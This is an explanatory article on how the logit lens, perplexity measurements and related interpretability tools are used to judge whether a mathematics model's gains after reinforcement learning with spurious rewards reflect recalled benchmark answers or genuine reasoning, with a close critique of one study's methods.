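# How logit lens, path patching and Jensen-Shannon divergence are used to tell recall from reasoning after reinforcement learning

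## Why gains from wrong rewards raise the question of recall

The logit lens, path patching and Jensen-Shannon divergence are tools used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. They help researchers study what a language model computes between reading a question and writing an answer. The logit lens turns an intermediate internal state into a prediction of the next word. Path patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another to see which parts of the network affect the outcome. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used all three to study whether a model that scores higher on mathematics problems after reinforcement learning has become better at working out the answers or at recalling them from its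 training data.

Some models' scores rise nearly as much when the feedback is random or wrong as when it is good. This makes the question of recall more pressing.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training stage that follows a model's initial training to predict text. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one to assign a reward, usually 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can easily check a final answer. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models after this kind of training, contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce one worked solution, with RLVR, which lets it try different solutions and reinforces those that reach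 the correct answer. The reward does not depend on whether the intermediate steps are correct. The model is called the base model before this stage and the tuned model after it.

Most of the relevant studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers with positive advantage and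 lowers it in those with negative advantage. If all sixteen answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Sixteen attempts are a noisy sample, so GRPO uses clipping to limit how far any one batch can move the model. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved more than a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent, from its value when the model wrote the answer, in the direction of the push. For example, a token that started at probability 0.5 gets no further upward push after it reaches 0.6 in a successful answer, and no further downward push after it reaches 0.4 in a failed one.

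### Gains without information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones and kept everything else the same. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model of about seven billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team had specialised for mathematics. They trained it on a large set of mathematics problems, with sixteen answers per problem and the 20 per cent clipping limit. They then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, of which the base model solved 49.4 per cent. The table gives the rise in percentage points for each reward.

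| Reward | An answer earns 1 when | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the base model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something, right or wrong, in the box for final answers | 13.8 |

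Spurious rewards are rewards unrelated or opposed to correctness, which covers the last three rows. (Shao and colleagues themselves class the format reward as weak; Yan and colleagues count it as spurious.)

The coin flip is the strangest case, because it carries no information about mathematics and yet produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This gain can't be explained by the model already getting most answers right. In that case most of the rewarded answers would be correct, but so would most of the answers penalised for scoring below the group average, and the pushes would cancel on average.

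Other model families did not respond in this way. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 per cent on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 per cent and gained about 7 points. No spurious reward added more than 0.4 points to either model, and most lowered the score. Qwen2.5 models without the extra specialisation in mathematics did improve when rewarded for wrong answers. The gains from spurious rewards therefore seem to depend on what a model learned earlier, probably from its pretraining data. Shao and colleagues draw the same inference.

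Another result in the study gives reason to suspect recall. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder competition that publishes new problems every year. On the 2024 exam, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, the changes from rewards other than the correct one ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing, but the fall from 10.2 to 4.5 or less is larger than that. The model may have already seen the 2024 problems, though the 2025 exam could also have been harder or less like the problems the model had practised on.

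The size of the gains also depends on the starting score. The untrained model scores from 49.4 to 68.8 on MATH-500, depending on the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the study in a critique that compares the scores reported in recent reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised ones. A low starting score can lead to a gain that has little to do with either reasoning or recall.

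Causes other than recall could also explain these gains. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a clipping bias that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, such as writing its solutions as Python code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists this bias, contamination (the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in the training data) and the model's general strength as possible explanations, and describes the question as open. It also notes reports of gains on models outside the Qwen family, so the contrast between families is less clear than it appeared in 2025.

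### The parts of a transformer

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each pass through the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, which is added to the input for the next pass. A solution of 300 tokens takes 300 passes, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes.

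Within a pass, every token position carries a vector, which in this model is a list of 3,584 numbers. The vector goes through 28 layers in turn. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the vector keeps the same shape throughout, so a researcher can read it at any depth or copy it from one run into another. A later layer can still cancel what an earlier one added. Yan and colleagues appear to number the layers from 0 to 27, since they refer to layers 26 and 27 as the final two.

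A layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of information from them. This is how the numbers in a question can reach the position where the model is writing its answer. Several units called heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and can use information from the rest of the text only if attention has already brought it in.

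The MLP in Qwen models is of a gated kind, with three weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the vector into a much longer list of candidate features. $W_{\text{gate}}$ produces a second list of the same length, which passes through a smooth function $\sigma$ and then multiplies the candidates one by one ($\odot$). A gate value near zero suppresses even a large candidate. $W_{\text{down}}$ then maps the result back to the original length so that the layer can add it to the residual stream.

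The same formula also describes the block neuron by neuron. Each entry in the long list is one neuron, with a strength that changes from token to token and a fixed output vector, its row of $W_{\text{down}}$. The block's output is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by its neuron's strength. Yan and colleagues call the strength a key and the row a value, following Geva and colleagues (2021), who described these blocks as key-value memories in which certain inputs switch a neuron on and the neuron then contributes its stored content. This description is helpful, and there is evidence for it from factual knowledge, but every MLP output has this form, even when the network is adding two numbers. Showing that the MLPs are important therefore does not by itself show that the network is using memory.

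After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, $W_U$, which yields a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W_U\big)$$

LN is the normalisation. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the residual stream partway through the network.

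### Three things called memorisation

Much of the disagreement over these results comes from the word "memorisation", which covers at least three behaviours.

Given the opening of a benchmark question, a model may complete the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Such recitation is good evidence of contamination, but weaker evidence about how the model solves the problem, because a training set can contain a question without its answer.

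A model may also retrieve an answer from memory. Training has fixed an association in its weights between the wording of the problem and "4", so the model produces "4" without calculating with the numbers in the problem. Such recall would make a benchmark score worthless as a measure of reasoning, because the same model could not solve a new problem. Yan and colleagues claim to have found this behaviour.

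A model may instead reuse a familiar method. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answers correctly when the numbers in well-known benchmark questions are changed, which a stored answer cannot explain. However, when the same questions are set in a different story, the model stops writing code. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one of the co-authors suggests that the training data may have held questions with the benchmark's wording but different integers, and concedes that nobody can be sure without seeing that data. Whether this counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition, since a pupil who has drilled the distance formula and applies it to new points is calculating. But such a skill may depend on the phrasing of one benchmark, in which case a high score is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than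 it seems.

One can't tell from the model's solution whether it recalled the answer or reasoned its way to it, as an example from Shao and colleagues shows. The problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short Python program, follows it with a line labelled as the program's output, 10.816653826391969, and ends with the correct answer, 3√13. The model had no access to an interpreter, so it produced the digits itself, and they match the square root of 117 to at least fifteen figures.

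The network may have computed the root in its layers as it wrote. Or it may have recalled the digits of √117 from its training text, where square roots of small numbers are common, and used them in an otherwise genuine calculation. It may also have associated the problem with 3√13 from the start, and written the code and the decimal because such text tends to come before such an answer. The written solution would look the same in all three cases.

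A model that writes out a long solution may still have recalled it, because benchmark problems circulate on the web with worked solutions. Training does not prevent this, since the reward depends on the final answer and is the same whether or not the written steps produced it. Conversely, a model that gives only an answer has not necessarily recalled it, because a network can do some arithmetic in a single forward pass.

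### The claim of a recall circuit

Yan and colleagues try to fill this gap by looking inside the network. In their account, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already held the answers to many benchmark problems before reinforcement learning but often failed to produce them, and training with spurious rewards opened a shortcut from the problem to the stored answer. They describe this shortcut as a circuit, a set of components that carry out a function together. They say that layers 18 to 20, which they name the Functional Anchor (the anchor layers, for short), trigger the retrieval, and that the layers from 21 on, the Structural Adapters or adapter layers, reshape the internal state to accommodate the anchor layers' signal without adding new knowledge. To test this, the researchers strengthened or weakened selected MLP neurons in the circuit, and they report that accuracy on contaminated problems rose or fell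 accordingly. This report follows the version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

In most of their measurements, Yan and colleagues compare two groups of problems. Wrong-to-right problems are those that the base model fails and the tuned model solves, and always-right problems are those that both solve. Yan and colleagues call the first group leakage samples and the second stable samples, and they treat differences between the groups as differences between recall and reasoning.

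A problem can move from wrong to right because the model has retrieved a stored answer, but also because it now puts its answer in the expected format, writes code more often, or stops repeating itself before it reaches the end. The tuned model also improves slightly on LiveMathBench, which the study uses as a leak-free control, and Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. So a problem's place in the wrong-to-right group cannot show that the model recalled its answer, and only the internal measurements could.

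## Signs of recall in the model's behaviour

Before anyone examined the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, researchers found signs of recall in what it writes and in the probabilities it gives to text. The model can finish many benchmark problems from their opening words, and training on wrong rewards makes it more confident in the right answers. Yan and colleagues build on both findings. They also use the model's results before and after training to decide which problems count as recalled, and their comparisons of the model's internals depend on that decision.

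### Finishing a problem from its opening words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the beginning of benchmark problems. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, wrote the rest of the question exactly, worked through it and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors, and answered that one. Mathematical skill would not help a model guess that the question concerned 2²⁴, so Qwen had very probably been trained on the text.

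Wu and colleagues calculated two main scores. The completion rate is the share of problems for which the model's continuation matches the missing text exactly. They also report ROUGE-L, a looser score based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in order. The answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the continuation contains the correct final answer, even though the model never received the whole question. In the main test, the model always chose its most likely next token (greedy decoding). It received the fragment without a chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message, so the fragment was presented as plain text to continue.

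The table gives the completion rates in per cent when the models received 80, 60 or 40 per cent of each problem. AMC stands for American Mathematics Competitions. LiveMathBench is a collection whose May 2025 version is newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% | 60% | 40% | Llama3.1-8B, 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
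| AMC (83) | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given 60 per cent of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. Neither model completed any LiveMathBench problems. The results at 80 per cent are weaker evidence, because the last fifth of a problem is often a phrase such as "find the value of x", which a model can guess. Both models completed five LiveMathBench problems at that length. With less than 60 per cent of the text, Llama's rate on MATH-500 dropped almost to zero while Qwen's stayed near 40 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the text of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training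 data.

The answers are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, and 72.2 per cent when given all of it. Wu and colleagues compare the 53.6 per cent with 2.4 per cent for Llama3.1-8B, but in this set-up that model solves only 1.6 per cent of the problems even with the full text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained further to follow instructions, is a better comparison. It solved more of the complete problems (83.6 per cent) but only 31.8 per cent of the partial ones. Skill in mathematics therefore does not explain the base model's success with partial problems, although an instruction-trained model may also be less likely to continue an incomplete text.

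A model could answer a fragment by recalling the answer, or by recalling the rest of the question and then solving it. The model completed 54.6 per cent of the fragments and answered 53.6 per cent correctly, but it solves only 72.2 per cent of whole problems. If it solved the restored problems at that rate and solved no others, it would answer about 39 per cent of the fragments correctly. The extra correct answers may come from recalled solutions, from questions that the model restored in slightly different words, or from the best-known problems being the easiest. Wu and colleagues favour recalled solutions because the continuations contain coherent working and Python code, but the model also writes working and code for unfamiliar problems.

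Prompt formatting also has a large effect. With the chat template, the base model's score falls from 72.2 to 50.6 per cent on whole MATH-500 problems and from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent on the 60 per cent fragments. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 is adaptation to the template, since the tuned model's score is close to the base model's score without the template.

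Further training can also hide contamination. Qwen3-8B-Base, from the next generation of the family, completed 32.0 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when given 60 per cent of their text, but Qwen3-8B, the version with further training, completed only 5.8 per cent. That training probably changed how the model responds to a fragment more than it changed what the model has stored. A low completion rate therefore does not prove that a model has never seen the problems.

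Yan and colleagues repeated the test on the base and tuned models and separated the results by group. On the wrong-to-right problems in MATH-500, the tuned model's continuations matched the original text more closely than the base model's and contained the right answer more often. On LiveMathBench they saw no discernible improvement, and Llama and OLMo did poorly no matter how much of the problem they received. Training on wrong rewards is unlikely to have taught Qwen the wording of test problems, so it probably made text already in the weights easier to retrieve. This fits the idea of a shortcut to stored answers. If Yan and colleagues wrapped the fragments in a chat template, the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the tuned model had learned to cope with the template and so completed more fragments of every familiar text.

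### Perplexity before and after training

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where $q_1$ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the answer after reading the prompt, $q_2$ the probability that it gives to the second token after reading the prompt and the first, and so on. Suppose the answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0625, the square root of that is 0.25, and the perplexity is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it was certain of every token.

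Yan and colleagues measured perplexity after 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards, both for the answer alone and for the full text, which includes the problem. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer perplexity fell during training while its full-text perplexity rose, a divergence they call the Perplexity Paradox. Both measures rose in Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed higher than on any other benchmark.

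They take the paradox as a sign of recall, in which the model gains a direct route from the problem to the stored answer at the expense of some of its general command of language. The fall in answer perplexity is surprising because the model became more confident in the right answers to the test problems even though the training rewarded wrong ones. Those answers, or the ability to work them out, must already have been in the model, but the measurement does not show which.

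The rise in full-text perplexity has little to do with recall. An answer is usually much shorter than a problem, so full-text perplexity mostly reflects how well the model predicts the problem's wording. For a 60-token problem with a two-token answer, if the problem's perplexity rises from 3.0 to 3.3 while the answer's halves from 4 to 2, full-text perplexity still rises from about 3.03 to 3.25. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answers and does nothing to preserve its ability to predict questions, which can drift whenever the weights change, whatever the reward. That ability also drifted in Llama and OLMo, where Yan and colleagues find no recall.

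This rise in perplexity is also somewhat at odds with the partial-prompt results. Yan and colleagues report that the tuned model became better at completing the wrong-to-right problems but worse at predicting the text of the benchmark as a whole. Both can be true, because a completion depends only on the model's first choice at each position, whereas perplexity depends on the probability of every token. Still, the recall explanation would fit the results better if the model had also become better at predicting the text of the problems it had supposedly learned to recognise. Perplexity figures for the wrong-to-right problems alone would show whether it had.

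Any training that makes a model answer more problems correctly would probably also lower its answer perplexity. Correct rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even more than incorrect ones did, so they would probably have this effect too, but Yan and colleagues report perplexity curves only for incorrect rewards. Llama and OLMo cannot show whether improvement alone lowers answer perplexity, because their scores barely improved under spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B trained on correct rewards would be a more useful control, since those rewards did raise its MATH-500 score and Yan and colleagues find no sign that it has stored the benchmark. If its answer perplexity fell while its full-text perplexity rose, the paradox would be a general effect of successful reinforcement learning.

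Sharpening could also lower answer perplexity. It shifts probability from a model's unlikely choices to its likely ones, without adding any new information. Suppose a model gives four candidate answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Squaring these numbers and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. The correct answer's perplexity falls from 2 to 1.44 if it was the first answer, but rises from 3.3 to 4 if it was the second.

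Sharpening should therefore help on benchmarks where the base model's most likely answer is often right and hurt where it is mostly wrong. This matches much of what Yan and colleagues found. Qwen's base model already solves at least half of MATH-500, where its answer perplexity fell, but only a few per cent of LiveMathBench, where perplexity stayed high. OLMo, whose perplexity rose, solved few MATH-500 problems to begin with. But they also report that answer perplexity fell on AIME and MinervaMath, where Qwen's base model gets most problems wrong.

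There is independent evidence that spurious rewards sharpen a model's outputs, making them more confident and predictable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found that the clipping bias in this kind of training reduces the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities. It also found that reducing entropy is not enough by itself to improve a model's scores. Sharpening may therefore explain part of the change in perplexity, while something else explains the extra correct answers.

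Learning the answer format could also make the correct answer more likely. A model that has learned to finish with a short number in a box will give more probability to short numbers in that position, including the right one. Measuring the perplexity of a plausible wrong answer in the same format could test this. Suppose the correct answer is 4. If the probability of 5 rose by as much as that of 4, the model would have learned what an answer looks like. If only 4 became more likely, formatting could not explain the change, though the model might still have calculated the answer rather than recalled it.

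Wu and colleagues ran a related test on 100 MATH-500 problems. They had a model trained on random rewards write answers, then recorded the probabilities that this model and its base model gave to the numbers in those answers. The probabilities were high in both models, but varied much more on freshly generated ten-step arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strong memory of the answers, but part of the contrast may come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. A competent model would also give a probability close to 1 to the number after "12 × 3 =" in a problem it had never seen, and the answers to the ten-step problems have long strings of decimals that are hard to get right.

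Yan and colleagues find further support in work on supervised fine-tuning. When a model learns its training examples too closely, its perplexity on new examples normally rises and its accuracy on them falls. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Test perplexity rose markedly, but accuracy did not fall. They call this over-memorisation, and attribute it to the model reproducing lines of reasoning from its training data and giving low probability to other valid solutions, including the reference solutions used to measure perplexity.

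The similarity to the Perplexity Paradox is limited. Ruan and colleagues' models memorised training solutions and then answered separate test problems correctly, so high perplexity together with a good score did not mean that the models were recalling the test answers. In their experiment, the perplexity of reference solutions rose, whereas Yan and colleagues attribute the rise in theirs to the wording of the problems. Still, perplexity and accuracy can diverge during training, so a rise in perplexity alone is weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers.

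### Sorting problems by their results before and after training

When Yan and colleagues measure the model's internals, they count every problem that went from wrong to right as recalled and every problem that was always right as reasoned. They infer how the model produced its answers from a single comparison of right and wrong answers.

A language model that samples its tokens can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Yan and colleagues' own case study for the logit lens uses such a problem. From the same prompt, the model reached the correct answer, 4, on one attempt and the wrong answer, 3, on another. If the base model solves a problem with probability $p_b$ and the tuned model with probability $p_t$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the problem ends up in the wrong-to-right group is

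$$P(\text{wrong-to-right}) = (1-p_b)\,p_t$$

Suppose training has changed nothing and both models solve a problem half the time. The base model would fail and the tuned model would succeed in a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) of all sortings, so the problem would count as recalled. It would count as reasoned in another quarter. The table shows how this works for problems of different difficulty, again assuming training has no effect.

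| Chance that either model solves the problem | Counts as recalled | Counts as reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 81% |
| 70% | 21% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

The two groups will also differ in difficulty. In a benchmark with equal numbers of these five kinds of problem, the models would solve the average always-right problem 74 per cent of the time and the average wrong-to-right problem 50 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared the network's internal states between the groups could then find a repeatable difference caused entirely by difficulty. Yan and colleagues say they compare matched questions, which would cancel out differences in difficulty, subject and length, but they do not describe how they matched them. Difficulty would be especially hard to match, because the base model solved every problem in one group and failed every problem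 in the other.

Extra attempts reduce this issue less than one might expect, because they only change which problems luck affects most. Yan and colleagues use one attempt per problem for MATH-500, two for MinervaMath and four for LiveMathBench, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With four attempts, a problem that the model solves only 16 per cent of the time has an even chance of at least one success. It would therefore land in the wrong-to-right group by chance as often as a problem with a 50 per cent success rate does with a single attempt.

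Yan and colleagues' own later results suggest that the sorting is unreliable. As a baseline for their layer-resetting experiments, they reran the base model on the wrong-to-right problems, all of which it had, by definition, failed before. This time it solved 78 per cent of those from MATH-500 and 50 per cent of those from MinervaMath. The tuned model solved 98 per cent of the MATH-500 group, so the real difference between the models on these problems was about 20 percentage points, not the 100 that the sorting implied. The labels were even less reliable for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Yan and colleagues retested the tuned version on 38 problems that it had supposedly solved after training, it solved only 15 (39.5 per cent).

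Luck in sampling could explain part of the 78 per cent, but probably not all of it. Shao and colleagues raised the MATH-500 score from 49.4 to 73.5 per cent with incorrect rewards. Under the assumptions most favourable to luck, the tuned model always solves the same 73.5 per cent of the problems, and the base model can solve only those, each with the same probability. That probability would be 49.4 divided by 73.5, or 67 per cent, so on a second run the base model would solve about 67 per cent of those it had failed on the first. If some problems were harder for it than others, its failures would be mostly hard ones and the figure would be lower. The reported 78 per cent is above this maximum, which suggests that something besides luck changed between the two runs. The argument isn't conclusive, because the group is small and Yan and colleagues' scores may differ from Shao and colleagues'.

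The most likely causes are differences in the prompt or the decoding settings. Yan and colleagues' paper does not state the settings for the sorting. The only temperature it gives, 0.7, applies to the logit-lens case study. (Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and greedy decoding uses no randomness.) If both runs had used greedy decoding and the same prompt, the base model would have repeated nearly all of its failures, so the prompt must have changed or at least one run must have used random sampling. Using a chat template in the sorting but not in the later test would have a large effect, since the template lowers the base model's score by more than 20 points in Wu and colleagues' measurements. The code that Yan and colleagues released may contain the settings, but without them a reader can't tell how many problems changed groups because of training and how many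 because of how the researchers ran the model.

A defender of the recall account could reply that the base model sometimes retrieved the stored answers and that training made the retrieval reliable. The 78 per cent would then be partly recall as well. But if the base model always retrieved a stored answer, the problem would be always-right, and Yan and colleagues would count it as reasoned. In Wu and colleagues' test, the base model could complete 273 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 from 60 per cent of the text, whereas the gain from incorrect rewards corresponds to only about 120 problems. Unless many other problems changed from right to wrong, a large share of the 273 must lie outside the wrong-to-right group, and many of them are probably always-right. The comparison may therefore have contaminated problems on both sides.

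To label problems more reliably, researchers would need to run both models many times on each problem, with the same prompt and settings. A rise from 0 to 30 successes in 32 attempts would not be luck, but a rise from 15 to 18 might be. Researchers could also count the problems that went from right to wrong. Luck alone would move about as many problems in that direction as in the other, so this count gives a rough idea of how many wrong-to-right changes are due to luck. Finally, they could use the partial-prompt test to label each problem separately. Problems whose text the base model can complete, and which it began to solve only after training, would be much better candidates for recall than the wrong-to-right group as a whole.

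### The status of MinervaMath and LiveMathBench

Yan and colleagues treat MATH-500 and MinervaMath as contaminated and LiveMathBench as clean. The partial-prompt test supports them on MATH-500 but not on MinervaMath, a set of 272 university-level problems. Given 60 per cent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one problem (0.37 per cent). Given 80 per cent, it completed eight and Llama3.1-8B completed six. The models' scores on a looser measure of overlap at 60 per cent were also close, at 31.2 for Qwen and 29.5 for Llama. By this test, MinervaMath resembles LiveMathBench much more than it resembles MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues do not include it among the benchmarks for which they report strong signs of contamination.

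Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath because its scores, like those of MATH-500, changed most under spurious rewards. Recall is supposed to explain that change, so the change cannot also be evidence that MinervaMath is contaminated. Their own version of the partial-prompt test provides some separate evidence, since the tuned model's completions and answers improved sharply on MinervaMath's wrong-to-right problems. However, that result covers only problems selected because the model improved on them, and it is hard to reconcile with a base model that could complete only one problem in 272.

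The evidence so far suggests that MinervaMath is not contaminated, but a test of exact wording would miss reworded problems or answers that appeared alone in the training data. Resetting layers lowered the tuned model's score on wrong-to-right problems from both MATH-500 and MinervaMath. If MinervaMath is clean, those layers matter even for problems whose answers the model never stored, which would count against calling them a recall circuit. If it is contaminated, the result repeats the MATH-500 finding on a second set of recalled problems.

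LiveMathBench is less likely to be contaminated, because the version Wu and colleagues tested came out after the model. Although 100 problems is a small sample, zero completions make a true completion rate above about 3 per cent unlikely. LiveMathBench's difficulty makes it a weaker control, however. Without the chat template, the base model solves 7 per cent of LiveMathBench and 72.2 per cent of MATH-500. Differences in the model's behaviour on the two benchmarks could therefore come from prior exposure to one of them or from the gap in difficulty. New problems as easy as those in MATH-500 would make a fairer comparison.

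Yan and colleagues give another reason to think that the small gains on LiveMathBench are different in kind. The same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They take this as support for explaining the gains without recall. The pattern fits that explanation, but recall would also produce it, since the stored answers would be the same under every reward. The observation would help to separate the two explanations only if the improved problems in MATH-500 varied with the reward.

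The simplest test of the sorting rule is to apply it to LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues did this and found a group of wrong-to-right problems there too. By their account, the benchmark is free of leaks, so the model cannot have recalled the answers to these problems. A problem can therefore go from wrong to right without any recall, and we cannot tell from the sorting how often this also happened in MATH-500.

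## Reading the answer layer by layer with the logit lens

Yan and colleagues looked for recall directly by using the logit lens to follow individual answers through the network. If a stored answer enters the network at a particular depth, the lens should show its probability jump there.

### How the lens works

The logit lens applies the model's output step partway through the network. A researcher picks a token position and a layer, normalises the residual stream $x$ after that layer and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$. Softmax then turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities.

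Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "3", "4" and "5", and their logits after some layer were 1, 2 and 0. Softmax first raises the number e (about 2.718) to each logit, which gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1. It then divides each of these by their sum, 11.11, to get probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. A network that stopped at this layer would therefore most likely write "4". Repeating the calculation after each of the 28 layers shows how the prediction develops.

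The model's final scores are $\mathrm{LN}(x + r)\,W_U$, where $r$ is the sum of what the remaining layers add. The lens sets $r$ to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing. They may still change that prediction.

Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single MLP to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so each block's contribution to the logits adds to the others (apart from the normalisation). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls this direct logit attribution.

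Reading an MLP's output alone can give a different top answer from reading the whole residual stream. Suppose the stream's logits for "3", "4" and "5" are 4, 1 and 0, and an MLP adds 0, 1 and 0. The MLP's output alone gives "4" a probability of 58 per cent. But the stream's new logits are 4, 2 and 0, so "4" only rises from 5 to 12 per cent, and "3" remains the most likely answer at 87 per cent.

Normalising the MLP's output before reading it can exaggerate the MLP's importance further, because normalisation scales every vector to a standard size. If it made this MLP's output five times larger, the reading for "4" would be 99 per cent, although the MLP's effect on the stream would be just as small. Yan and colleagues include normalisation in their formula for the lens, but they don't say whether they also normalised the MLP outputs.

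### How far to trust a reading

The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. The early layers often produced nonsense, later ones produced words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the prediction was often close to the final one. The post suggests that the method works because layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream tends to keep the same format. But a network could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish.

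In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, but the lens showed "plasma" only in the last few layers. The network must have carried the word in some other form until then, so a token's late appearance in the lens doesn't mean that the information arrived late.

The lens works worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it gave few sensible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the OPT model, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

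They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its probability for each token over many texts and comparing the result with the same average for the model's real output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave the tokens the model favours, on geometric average, a sixteenth to a thirty-second of the probability the model gave them. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

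Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell x + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

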